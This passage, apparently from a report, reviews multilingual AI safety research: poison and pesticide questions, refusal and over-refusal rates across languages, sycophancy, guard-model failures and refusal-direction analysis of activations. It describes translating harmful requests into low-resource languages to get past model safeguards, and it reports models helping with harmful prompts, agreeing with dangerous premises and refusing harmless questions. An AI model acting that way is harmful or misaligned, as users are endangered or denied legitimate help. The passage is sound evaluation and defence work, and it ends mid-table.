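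The study is meant to demonstrate a method, and one shed is too small a sample to estimate an error rate for farms in general. The result is acceptable for a researcher who plans to check the list anyway, but a worker who relies on the model to tell a herbicide from a fertiliser would be in trouble if one answer in four were wrong.

Some products have no reliable label to photograph. In Nigeria, *otapiapia* is the everyday name for locally made insecticides that contain dichlorvos. Households use them against mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites. The name is Igbo for roughly "that which devours completely" and doesn't identify the ingredients. According to *Haematological, Biochemical and Antioxidant Changes in Wistar Rats Exposed to Dichlorvos*, otapiapia contains between 1 and 10 percent dichlorvos.

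A model could therefore link otapiapia to the right chemical and still misjudge its strength by a factor of ten. If someone has swallowed it, a good answer has to explain that nobody can tell the dose from the name. The four-way test would not detect this problem, because it assumes that a market name and a chemical name refer to the same thing.

### Questions that start locally

A question about the First Amendment to the United States Constitution still tests knowledge of American law when it is translated into perfect Bengali. A correct answer is useful evidence that a model can apply in Bengali what it probably learned from English text. But a shopkeeper in Dhaka is more likely to need Bangladeshi law, and a model could answer questions about the First Amendment correctly without being able to help her.

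A translated exam also leaves out half of the four-way test, because it has no questions about market names. Better translation would not add them, so someone who lives in the place has to write them.

Mosolova and Seddah list several collections, including BLEnD, CulturalBench and LatamQA, that test knowledge of customs, traditions and social norms in different societies. They also cite surveys that criticise such tests for reducing a culture to fixed facts, often in multiple-choice form. A question about which dish people eat at a festival is easy to grade, but it may not show whether a model can help someone cook it.

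Mosolova and Seddah built their own test, TriviaRoomQA, from questions that people wrote for quizzes. It has 3,300 questions in English, French, Italian, Spanish, German and Dutch, and another 5,340 in French only. They tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each question had four options, and the one a model gave the highest probability counted as its answer. The models did well on history, geography and mathematics, and worse on celebrities, music, films and news. All 30 chose the correct diameter for a golden sphere in Auroville, a town in India, but only four correctly chose what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, receives from a merchant.

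The models averaged 51 percent in both English and French, and 45 to 47 percent in the other four languages. Many of the strongest models did better in French than in English, including Llama 3.1 70B, an American model, which got 66 percent right in French and 63 percent in English. The choice of topics may explain this, since most of the questions in the collection exist only in French and the quizzes may favour subjects that French speakers write about. If so, question writers can influence which language gets the higher scores, and a test first written in English may overstate how well models do in English.

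In a small comparison of models with people, people's scores fell gradually as questions on a topic got harder. On topics where the models did badly, they scored about as low on the easy questions as on the hard ones. A fact that every adult in a town knows can therefore be as difficult for a model as an obscure detail. Nearly everyone in Inuwa-Dutse's survey knew the market poisons fiya-fiya and shinkafar bera to be toxic, but the model recognised neither.

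None of the six languages is low-resource. *BertaQA* (2024) comes closer to a low-resource setting by comparing questions about the Basque Country with questions of global interest. On average across its eight subjects, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 47 percent of the local questions and 66 percent of the global ones correctly. GPT-4 Turbo did much better on both, at about 69 and 89 percent, but the gap between local and global questions stayed at about 20 points. Even when the questions were in English, some models came close to random guessing on the hardest local ones.

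GPT-4 Turbo's gap between local and global questions was smallest on society and traditions, where it answered 83 percent of local questions and 90 percent of global ones correctly. On cinema and shows, the figures were 64 and 93 percent. This may be because encyclopedias describe Basque traditions more thoroughly than Basque television. If the same is true elsewhere, a model might describe a wedding custom correctly and still not recognise a product from the local market, so a good score on customs would be weak evidence of safety. Both GPT models date from before mid-2024, and the gap may have changed since.

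### Looking up substances in a database

A system can look up facts that its model lacks. *Building Resource-Constrained Language Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes Tox-chat, an assistant that answers questions in Korean about toxic chemicals using Tox-info, a Korean government database. Tox-chat is based on Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a public agency to run on its own computers.

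Tox-chat searches its database in stages, much as a person would. If a user asks what to do about benzopyrene poisoning, it first runs a word search that returns ten sections, and a language model summarises the relevant parts. Tox-chat can then find the substance's entry by name, read the table of contents, and open the section on emergency treatment. Other tools look up toxic doses and cancer classifications. It is instructed not to add anything from outside the database.

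The researchers also trained the small model on 971 conversations in which a larger GPT model used the same tools. An automatic grader then checked whether the answers to 50 new questions agreed with the database:

| Model | No database | With the database | With the database and extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 84% | Not tested |

The database made a large difference to both models. Cho and colleagues point out that their small trained model, Tox-chat, did better than GPT-4o did without the database, but the difference is only five answers out of 50. Even if Tox-chat did better on five questions and worse on none, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in sixteen. The comparison also favours Tox-chat, because the grader checked the answers against the same database Tox-chat had just read.

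Fourteen people with some background in chemicals, food or toxicology tried the trained assistant (Tox-chat) and two other versions of Llama. Ten judged Tox-chat the most accurate and reliable. A comparison with GPT-4o included a question about gallium hydroxide, which the paper describes as a compound that does not exist. GPT-4o described it as real, while Tox-chat pointed out the supposed mistake and redirected the user to gallium trichloride. Cho and colleagues count this as a success for Tox-chat.

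However, gallium hydroxide does exist and occurs in nature as the rare mineral söhngeite. The assistant apparently treated a substance missing from its database as nonexistent and offered a different one with a similar name. This would be dangerous in an assistant for market products. If a user asks about a poison that the database does not list, the assistant should say that it has no information, and if it suggests a similar name, it should ask whether the user meant that.

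Searching by words can cause the same kind of mistake. Cho and colleagues found that their word search often returned passages that shared words with the question but covered something else, which led to invented answers. In a Hausa version, a search for *shinkafar bera* might return passages about rice. Letting the model search for the substance by name and then open specific sections helped in Korean. In a separate comparison, agreement with the database was 70 percent with these extra steps and 54 percent without them.

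Korean has far more digital text than Hausa, and Tox-chat depends on a detailed national database that many countries may not have. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that the ban on outside information makes the answers less fluent and less complete. They note that they did not train the assistant to handle malicious requests, and that none of their scenarios involved a user who wanted to poison someone.

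A system can also check farming advice before sending it. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes an assistant for farmers in Ghana in which one language model drafts advice and a second one audits it. The example in its instructions concerns fall armyworm, a caterpillar, on maize near Ejura in the Ashanti Region, with rain due within 24 hours. The second model must confirm that every pesticide in the draft is on Ghana's register, that the dose is safe for the crop's stage of growth, and that no regional ban applies. If the draft breaks a rule, the second model returns an error code and instructions for rewriting the draft.

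One of these error codes appears to cover pesticides that are not approved for the crop. Such a check might have saved Wu's sesame in Anhui, where the app recommended a herbicide that kills sesame. It would help less when a farmer asks whether a bottle of otapiapia is safe to spray on vegetables. The audit compares the pesticides in the model's answer with the register, so if the model misidentifies otapiapia as a registered product, the advice could pass every check and still be wrong for what is in the bottle.

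## Refusals and harmful answers across languages

A model should tell a farmer what is in a bottle of the pesticide otapiapia but refuse to explain how to poison a relative with it, whatever language the question is in. Researchers test for both by giving a model harmful and harmless prompts in several languages and comparing the answers. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages raised their success rate against GPT-4's safeguards from under 1 percent to 79 percent (cited in Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*).

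### Sorting the answers

In a matched test, each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, and both exist in every language. Researchers can then sort the answers like this:

| What the model does | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Harmful help | Useful answer |
| Declines | Proper refusal | Over-refusal |
| Gives an irrelevant or incoherent answer | Non-engagement | Non-engagement |

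A model that does not understand a harmful request usually can't help with it. A test that counts only harmful answers therefore scores gibberish the same as a refusal, so non-engagement needs its own row.

Suppose a model gets 100 harmful prompts in English and the same 100 in a language X (the numbers are invented):

| | English | Language X |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 20 | 20 |
| Proper refusal | 80 | 30 |
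| Non-engagement | 0 | 50 |
| Harmful share of all prompts | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful share of understood prompts | 20% | 40% |

The model gives harmful help equally often in both languages, but this rate includes prompts it didn't understand. It understood only 50 of the prompts in X and gave harmful help with 20 of those (40%), so the equal rates don't show that it is equally safe in both languages.

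The 20 percent figure is the right measure of the current risk of misuse, because an incoherent answer doesn't help a poisoner. The 40 percent figure is a guess at the risk if the developers improve the model's grasp of X without changing its refusals. The model would then help with 40 out of 100 prompts if it treated the 50 it failed to understand like the ones it already understands. Those 50 may differ from the rest, so the true number could be anywhere from 20 to 70.

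Harmless prompts are needed to test whether the model refuses selectively in X, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone. Suppose the model also fails to understand 50 of 100 harmless prompts in X, refuses 20 and answers 30. It then refuses 40 percent of the harmless prompts it understands, compared with 60 percent of the harmful ones, so it barely distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

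### Requests the model does not understand

Something close to this happened in an October 2026 study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) compiled 400 harmful prompts in English, more than half of them new and written for Nigerian circumstances, and translated them into both languages. The prompts covered abusive language, harmful instructions, political manipulation and cultural stereotypes, and each stated its harmful purpose openly. Six models answered all 1,200 prompts. Two native speakers per language then scored a sample of 2,160 answers for harm and, separately, for whether the model had understood the prompt.

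| Model | Harmful in English | Harmful in Pidgin | Harmful in Yoruba | Refused in English | Refused in Yoruba | Understood in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 69% | 55% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 47% | 1% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 38% | 0% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 5% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 21% | 0% | 8% |
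| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 34% | 1% | 8% |

Qwen3 had the lowest rate of harmful answers of any model in Yoruba, but it understood only 8 percent of the prompts and refused almost none, so the low rate doesn't show that it is safe. In Pidgin, which shares many words with English, it understood 87 percent of the prompts and gave harmful answers to 28 percent, more than twice its English rate.

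GPT-4o Mini is the clearest case of refusals failing to carry over to another language. It understood most of the Yoruba prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 47 percent to 1 percent and its rate of harmful answers rose by 23 percentage points. With about 120 scored answers per model in each language, the margin of error on that rise is roughly 11 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

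Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything in Yoruba and gave fewer harmful answers than in English. This is easy to miss in the abstract, which contrasts refusal rates of up to 69 percent in English with rates as low as 0 percent in Yoruba, because the two figures come from different models. Gemini had the 69 percent rate in English, while the two Llama models and Aya had the 0 percent rate in Yoruba.

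Annotators judged that GPT-4o Mini understood only 50 percent of the English prompts, fewer than in Yoruba. But the model refused 47 percent of the English prompts, and a stock refusal doesn't show whether the model understood, so the annotators may have marked many refusals as failures to understand. This affects the Yoruba scores less, because five of the six models hardly ever refused in Yoruba.

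Calculating how often a model gives harmful answers to prompts it understands requires the number of answers that were both harmful and understood. Dividing all harmful answers by the understood prompts, as in the invented example, can mislead because some harmful answers come without understanding. Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 11 percent of Yoruba prompts but understood only 8 percent. Anyanwu and colleagues found that it sometimes repeated the prompt word for word, and repeating a slur could count as harm. For Llama 3.3 in Yoruba, both figures are 31 percent, which would suggest that it helped with practically every request it understood, but some of its harmful answers may also have come without understanding.

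Refusal rates also varied with the kind of harm. The six models most often refused requests for harmful instructions, the category closest to poisoning, but still gave harmful answers to 27 percent of them in English and the same share in Pidgin. Prompts about stereotypes of Nigerian groups had the worst results, with 44 percent harmful answers in Pidgin. The study included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether Gemini, which refused often, would also have refused harmless requests. All six models are more than a year old.

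Current leading models seem to have less trouble with comprehension, at least in languages with plenty of text. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on 450 harmful prompts for each of ten countries, in languages including French, Korean, Hindi, Indonesian and Arabic. It counted irrelevant and incoherent answers separately from refusals. The share of irrelevant and incoherent answers was close to zero for the ten leading international models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus.

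The other 27 models were made for a particular country, and some of them were safe only in the way that Qwen3 was safe in Yoruba. CroissantLLM, a French-English model, gave harmful answers to 8 percent of the French prompts, but it scored close to chance on a test of general knowledge. Seven of the 27 gave harmful answers to fewer than 35 percent of prompts, and in four of those seven, non-engagement was more common than refusal.

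Local models that gave fewer harmful answers tended to have higher rates of non-engagement (a correlation of −0.81). The scoring partly explains this, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge, because an irrelevant answer can't also count as harmful. A weak model can fail to understand a request in almost any language, even French, one of the best-resourced in the world, so non-engagement depends on the model as well as on the amount of text in the language.

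In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in ten African languages. They call it "incidental non-assistance", meaning that the model fails to help because its answer is garbled, and the failure looks like caution. They had GPT-5.6 Sol grade answers from ten models on safety, cultural understanding and language quality, in the African languages and in English translation. One of the ten, gpt-oss-20b, is the model from the Hausa poison case. It scored 53.7 out of 100 for language quality in English and 6.4 in the African languages, which included Hausa. This gap makes it more plausible that a weak grasp of Hausa partly explains the two poison answers, though the scores alone don't explain them.

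### Refusing harmless questions

Over-refusal can be dangerous as well as annoying, for instance if a farmer gets no answer about storing a pesticide.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, tested for this with 500 prompts, 125 of them plainly harmless. Native speakers translated them from English into 12 South Asian languages, from Hindi and Bengali to Odia and Nepali. Ten models answered all 6,000, and GPT-4o sorted the 60,000 answers into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. These are the shares for six of the models, over all languages and prompts:

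| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Most of the models rarely refused harmless prompts, but Mistral 7B refused 77 of 125 (61.6 percent) in Punjabi. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also found that Mistral and Qwen over-refused disproportionately in Tamil, Odia and Bengali. Despite Mistral's frequent refusals, nearly half of all its answers counted as unsafe.

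Qwen1.5 gave safe answers to 4.6 percent of all prompts. Even if all of those answers were to harmless prompts, it handled fewer than one in five harmless prompts well. None of the four labels covers a failure to engage with the prompt, so a reply that the model can't read Punjabi may count as a refusal, and a nonsensical answer counts as ambiguous. More than half of Qwen's answers in Odia were labeled ambiguous. Both models are small and more than two years old.

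The figure that people are likeliest to quote from the study is 12.8 percent. This is how often a model's answers to one prompt got the same label in all 12 languages. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri conclude that safety judgements diverge for nearly 90 percent of prompts, which is true but sounds worse than it is, because a single odd label among 12 breaks the agreement. Suppose each answer had an 84 percent chance of getting the prompt's usual label, independently of the others. All 12 would then match only about 12 percent of the time:

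0.84¹² ≈ 0.12

Some of the disagreement may come from GPT-4o's labelling rather than the models' answers. The guidelines count a clear and appropriate refusal as safe but also have a separate label for refusals, so GPT-4o could label two equivalent refusals differently. Asking each question 12 times in Hindi would have shown how much the labels vary when the language stays the same.

Models gave more safe answers in Hindi and Marathi, and more refusals and ambiguous answers in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi. This is roughly what one would expect if models know the larger languages better.

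### Agreeing with a dangerous premise

The Hausa poison questions did not call for a refusal. Part of gpt-oss-20b's mistake was accepting their premise. The part of these tests closest to an ordinary person asking about a poison is the one on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right.

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured sycophancy in six open models and 38 languages. Each prompt states an opinion, invites the model to agree, and comes with two prewritten replies, one that agrees and one that disagrees or declines. The prompts cover 33 topics, from diet and technology to drug use and illegal plans, with 150 prompts per topic, or 4,950 per language. Translation models produced the other language versions, and two volunteers per language checked every prompt.

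The models did not write anything. For each reply, Shah and colleagues calculated how likely the model found its tokens on average:

S = (1/N) × Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens in the reply, and dividing by it keeps long replies from losing because of their length. If the agreeing reply had the higher S, the model counted as sycophantic on that prompt. The languages fall into three groups: 19 with a lot of text, 14 with less (including Hindi, Bengali and Tamil), and five that are almost absent from instruction tuning (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia).

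| Model | 19 larger languages | 14 with less text | 5 scarcest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model preferred the agreeing reply more often in the lowest-resource languages than in the larger ones. The increase was about as large on dangerous topics as on neutral ones (19.8 and 18.2 points for Qwen 2.5), so safety training gave no extra protection where mistakes would do the most harm. Sarvam-M, built for Indian languages, did as well in the middle group as in the larger languages, but much worse in the lowest-resource ones.

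Shah and colleagues chose this method so that a model's poor writing in Lao or Khmer would not distort the results, but poor reading still can. A model that could not tell the two replies apart would prefer the agreeing one about half the time. The average over the six models rises from 27 percent in the larger languages to 48 percent in the lowest-resource ones, which is consistent with the models guessing more often.

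In the worst results, several models preferred the agreeing reply on dangerous topics more than 70 percent of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is hard to explain by guessing. A bias towards the word "yes" might explain it, since all the agreeing replies that Shah and colleagues print as examples begin with that word, and a model may rate it a likely start to an answer without understanding the rest. Prompts with true premises would help to settle this, because a model biased towards "yes" would agree with both true and false premises, while one that understands the question should agree only with the true ones.

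The distinction hardly matters to the person asking. A model that misunderstands a request for help with a crime usually gives the criminal nothing useful, but if it misunderstands a mother's question about whether her child can eat a seed and says yes, the child may eat it. The method does not measure how often a model would actually write such an answer. The six models also have at most 24 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the largest systems.

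Choi and colleagues studied a related problem using current models and full answers. In the second part of their test, a user asks for help with an everyday task and mentions in passing something that breaks a local taboo or law, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where people associate them with death. The ten leading models detected the problem 83.2 percent of the time when the question was directly about the sensitive detail, but 49.9 percent of the time when it was one detail in a larger task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the larger tasks, with 76.1 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, with 11.5 percent.

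The average on those tasks was 69.5 percent for the United States and under 40 percent for India and Türkiye. Each country has its own scenarios and one language, so the test can't show how much of the gap comes from language and how much from customs. Bad manners are also much less serious than poisoning. But a user who doesn't know that a product is dangerous will often mention it in the same way, as one ingredient in a question about dinner.

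### Evidence against a simple decline

The Hausa audit by Said and Sani is the main challenge to the idea that models are always less safe in low-resource languages. They worded 60 harmful requests about local matters, such as fraud and election interference, in four ways each, which gave 240 answers per model in each language. Native speakers wrote the Hausa versions.

| Model | Safe answers in English | Safe answers in Hausa | Difference in points |
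|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 30.8% | −14.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.4% | 27.9% | +2.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 37.1% | 44.6% | +7.5 |

Only GPT-5.1 did worse in Hausa. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on each difference would be 8 to 9 points, so GPT-5.1's decline is probably real, while the other two models may have no gap. The true margins are somewhat wider because each request was worded four ways, and answers to different wordings of the same request are not independent.

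A paired analysis would be more precise, but the published counts are inconsistent. GPT-5.1 gave about 35 fewer safe answers in Hausa than in English, so at least that many prompts must have had a safe answer in English and an unsafe one in Hausa, but Said and Sani count 18.

They suggest that Claude did better in Hausa because it was less sure of the language and refused more readily. If so, Claude might also refuse harmless Hausa questions, but the audit included none. The audit also didn't count non-engagement separately. The results are therefore good evidence against a universal decline, but weaker evidence that Claude is safer in Hausa.

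Other results also don't fit a simple decline in safety from high-resource to low-resource languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English. In XL-SafetyBench, the ten leading models gave harmful answers to 42.2 percent of prompts in Hindi, 43.6 percent in French and 48.3 percent in Spanish, though English was lowest at 34.5 percent and Arabic highest at 57.0 percent. These rates are far higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers kept prompts that had already drawn harmful answers from another model.

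The rate of harmful answers varied much more by model than by language. Averaged over the ten countries, it ranged from 2.8 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 98.8 percent for Mistral Large 3. Even so, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate was 9.1 percent on the Arabic prompts, compared with 0.4 percent on the American ones.

In the most recent comparison in low-resource languages, by Azime and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 out of 100 for safety in English and 96.7 in ten African languages. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.0 to 32.2. A model from the same family as Luna did the grading, which may have inflated Luna's scores, but only a very large bias could explain why Llama's score fell so much further. As with the diagnosis of patients in Polish, the strongest model had almost no gap between languages, while an older open model had a large one.

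When a model fails to refuse harmful requests in one language, it may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected it and helped anyway. Telling these apart requires looking at the model's internal activations as well as its answers.

### Guard models

A company that can't retrain its chatbot can add a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The guard also has to work in the user's language. If it doesn't, it may block harmless messages or let harmful ones through.

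Sabadin and colleagues tested three guard models on hate speech in 11 languages. For each language they used hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swear words, and harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult in order to object to it. The results for the two larger guards in four of the languages were:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
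|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 63.0% | 5.0% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards raise the fewest false alarms in Hindi because they miss so much harmful content there, so false alarms alone make them look best for Hindi speakers. This is the non-engagement problem in a different kind of system.

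A larger guard model barely helped in the two weakest languages, Arabic and Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often each guard ranks a hateful sentence above a harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. In the other nine languages, the average rose from 0.65 with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Individual native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on a comparable measure.

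Arabic and Hindi both have a lot of text, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. The Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, as many people type Hindi, rather than Devanagari. A guard might also make mistakes on Hausa typed with a plain *b* instead of *ɓ*.

The developers built these guards to judge requests to a chatbot, not to detect hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that makes competing safety systems. The researchers published the results for every language and used public test sentences, so the comparison is easy to check.

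Azime and colleagues tested guards on requests to chatbots in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Their AfriGuard collection has about 1,000 test prompts per language. Each local scenario comes with two harmful and two harmless prompts, so a guard can't classify them all correctly from the subject alone.

They scored the guards with F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts a guard catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Nearly half of the guards scored 53.1 or less out of 100, and guessing would score about 50 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the others were more likely to flag harmless prompts. General-purpose models usually did better than the specialised guards, and the best open one, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted to African languages,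 scored 90.6.

AfriGuard is also meant to give developers training data to address these problems. Azime and colleagues used an expanded version to train a guard with only 270 million parameters, small enough to run on one ordinary computer. They report that it performs competitively with models up to 30 times its size. They also trained a program to recognise refusals in African languages, which scored over 90, compared with under 70 for an existing multilingual program. This program should help separate refusals from garbled answers in later tests.

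Training the chatbots themselves also helped, but unevenly. After training on AfriGuard's prompts and answers, Tiny Aya Earth, a small Cohere model, raised its score for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in the African languages from 75.5 to 86.8. When it failed to help, it also gave a proper refusal more often. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model adapted for African languages improved mainly on the English versions and got worse at identifying the type of harm.

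These gains may shrink in real use. Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and prompts, Google Translate translated them, and native speakers checked and corrected the translations. The test scenarios were new to the trained guard, but they came from the same process as its training data, which gave it an advantage over the older guards. Messages from real users, with slang, misspellings and two languages in one sentence, could be harder.

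A guard that checks only the user's prompt would also correctly let the Hausa poison questions through. To catch the model's mistake, it would also have to check the answer and identify *shinkafar bera* as a rat poison.

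## What happens inside the model

In the Yoruba test by Anyanwu and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini refused almost none of the harmful prompts. If the model didn't detect the harm, it probably needs more training in Yoruba, but if it detected the harm and complied anyway, it might need only a small adjustment.

### Reading a model's activations

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 3,584 numbers per token. Researchers usually save the activation of the prompt's last token, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt.

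To find the refusal direction, they run many harmful and harmless prompts through the model and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Averaging removes most of what is specific to a single prompt and leaves whatever consistently differs between the two sets. That should include harmfulness, but it also includes length or style if the harmful prompts are longer or more formal.

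Suppose an activation had only two numbers. In English, harmless prompts average (1, 1) and harmful ones average (5, 4). The refusal direction is then (4, 3), and its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5. To project a prompt onto this direction, multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the length. A prompt in language X with the activation (1, 4) scores:

(1 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 3.2

These are the averages for English and two invented languages:

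| | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | Harmless score | Harmful score | Share of the English difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (5, 4) | 1.4 | 6.4 | 100% |
| Language X | (3, 1) | (1, 4) | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4% |
| Language Y | (0, 1) | (2, 2.5) | 0.6 | 3.1 | 50% |

If the model refuses prompts that score above 3.9, halfway between the English averages for harmful and harmless prompts, it will answer a typical harmful prompt in both X and Y. In Y, harmful prompts still score clearly higher than harmless ones, so the model has the information to tell them apart but doesn't use it to refuse the harmful ones.

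The result for language X is harder to interpret. Its two averages are farther apart than those in Y (3.6 units against 2.5), but the line between them is almost at right angles to the English direction. The model may recognise harm in X in a way that isn't connected to refusal, or the distance may have nothing to do with harm. A low score on the English direction is consistent with either explanation.

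### Whether languages share a refusal direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a direction computed from English prompts also governs refusals in other languages. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages and found that the directions for different languages were roughly parallel. For this part of the study, they used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B.

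"Safety-aligned" languages are those in which a model already refuses harmful prompts reliably. Yoruba did not qualify, since Llama complied with 82.9 percent of harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 1.9 percent in English. In every language, the study also excluded harmful prompts that the model was more likely to answer than refuse. The match between directions is less surprising when all the harmful prompts used to compute them tend to trigger a refusal. The result is good evidence that many languages share a refusal mechanism, but it is little help in understanding the prompts that the mechanism misses.

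Wang and colleagues attribute those misses to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama complied with just 3.5 percent of the harmful German prompts even though its separation score was lower in German (0.22 out of a maximum of 1) than in Yoruba (0.32). The researchers also warn that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

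Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (August 2026) tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts to produce literal versions, then reworded these into localized prompts. In a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, for example, they replaced *bandia* with *feki*, another word for fake.

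Oppong and colleagues then calculated how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained along the English direction, as in the last column of the invented example. Each cell gives the literal result first and the localized one second:

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
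| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Less than 10 percent of the English signal remained in every case except Swahili in Llama. A negative number means harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. Localizing the prompts lowered the figure further in Hausa and Twi, but only by 1 to 3 points.

The literal and localized prompts had almost the same direction. Oppong and colleagues measured cosine similarities between them of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. They suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but don't connect them to refusal.

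The high similarity is weak evidence for that. Both directions start from the same harmless average, and the two versions of a prompt may differ by a single word, so a model that understood neither version could produce the same result. The highest similarity in the study was for Twi in Qwen, yet in the Twi example that Oppong and colleagues print, Qwen answered both versions in French, with the same apology that the question seemed to be in Wolof. They also cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as proof that the model understood a harmful request, but they note beside that example that it failed to understand one version and had limited understanding of the other.

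The sources of the harmless prompts are a bigger problem. Oppong and colleagues took the English ones from a collection of safety prompts, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the Hausa and Swahili ones from Aya. The harmful and harmless Twi prompts therefore differ in type of text as well as in harmfulness, and that difference in type isn't the same as in English. This could make the English and Twi directions differ even in a model that detected harm equally well in both languages.

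Oppong and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, and the results don't match the activations neatly either. The chance averaged about 1 percent. It was highest for Hausa, at nearly 4 percent, even though Hausa's share of the English signal was close to zero or negative in all three models.

### Recognising harm without refusing

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto report results that look more like language Y. They extended the prompts of Wang and colleagues to 23 languages and computed one direction from ten high-resource languages together. They call it a harmfulness direction but calculate it the same way.

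Llama, Qwen and Gemma refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, but 43.9 percent in Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. In most of the 23 languages, a harmful prompt scored higher on the shared direction than a harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still generally scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in high-resource languages.

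If low scores cause the missing refusals, raising them should bring refusals back. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. When the classifier labelled a prompt as harmful, the program strengthened the signal along the shared direction. (It also adjusted the activations for prompts labelled harmless.) They measured selective refusal, the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, in percentage points:

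| Model | Unmodified | Classifier without local examples | Classifier with local examples |
|---|---|---|---|
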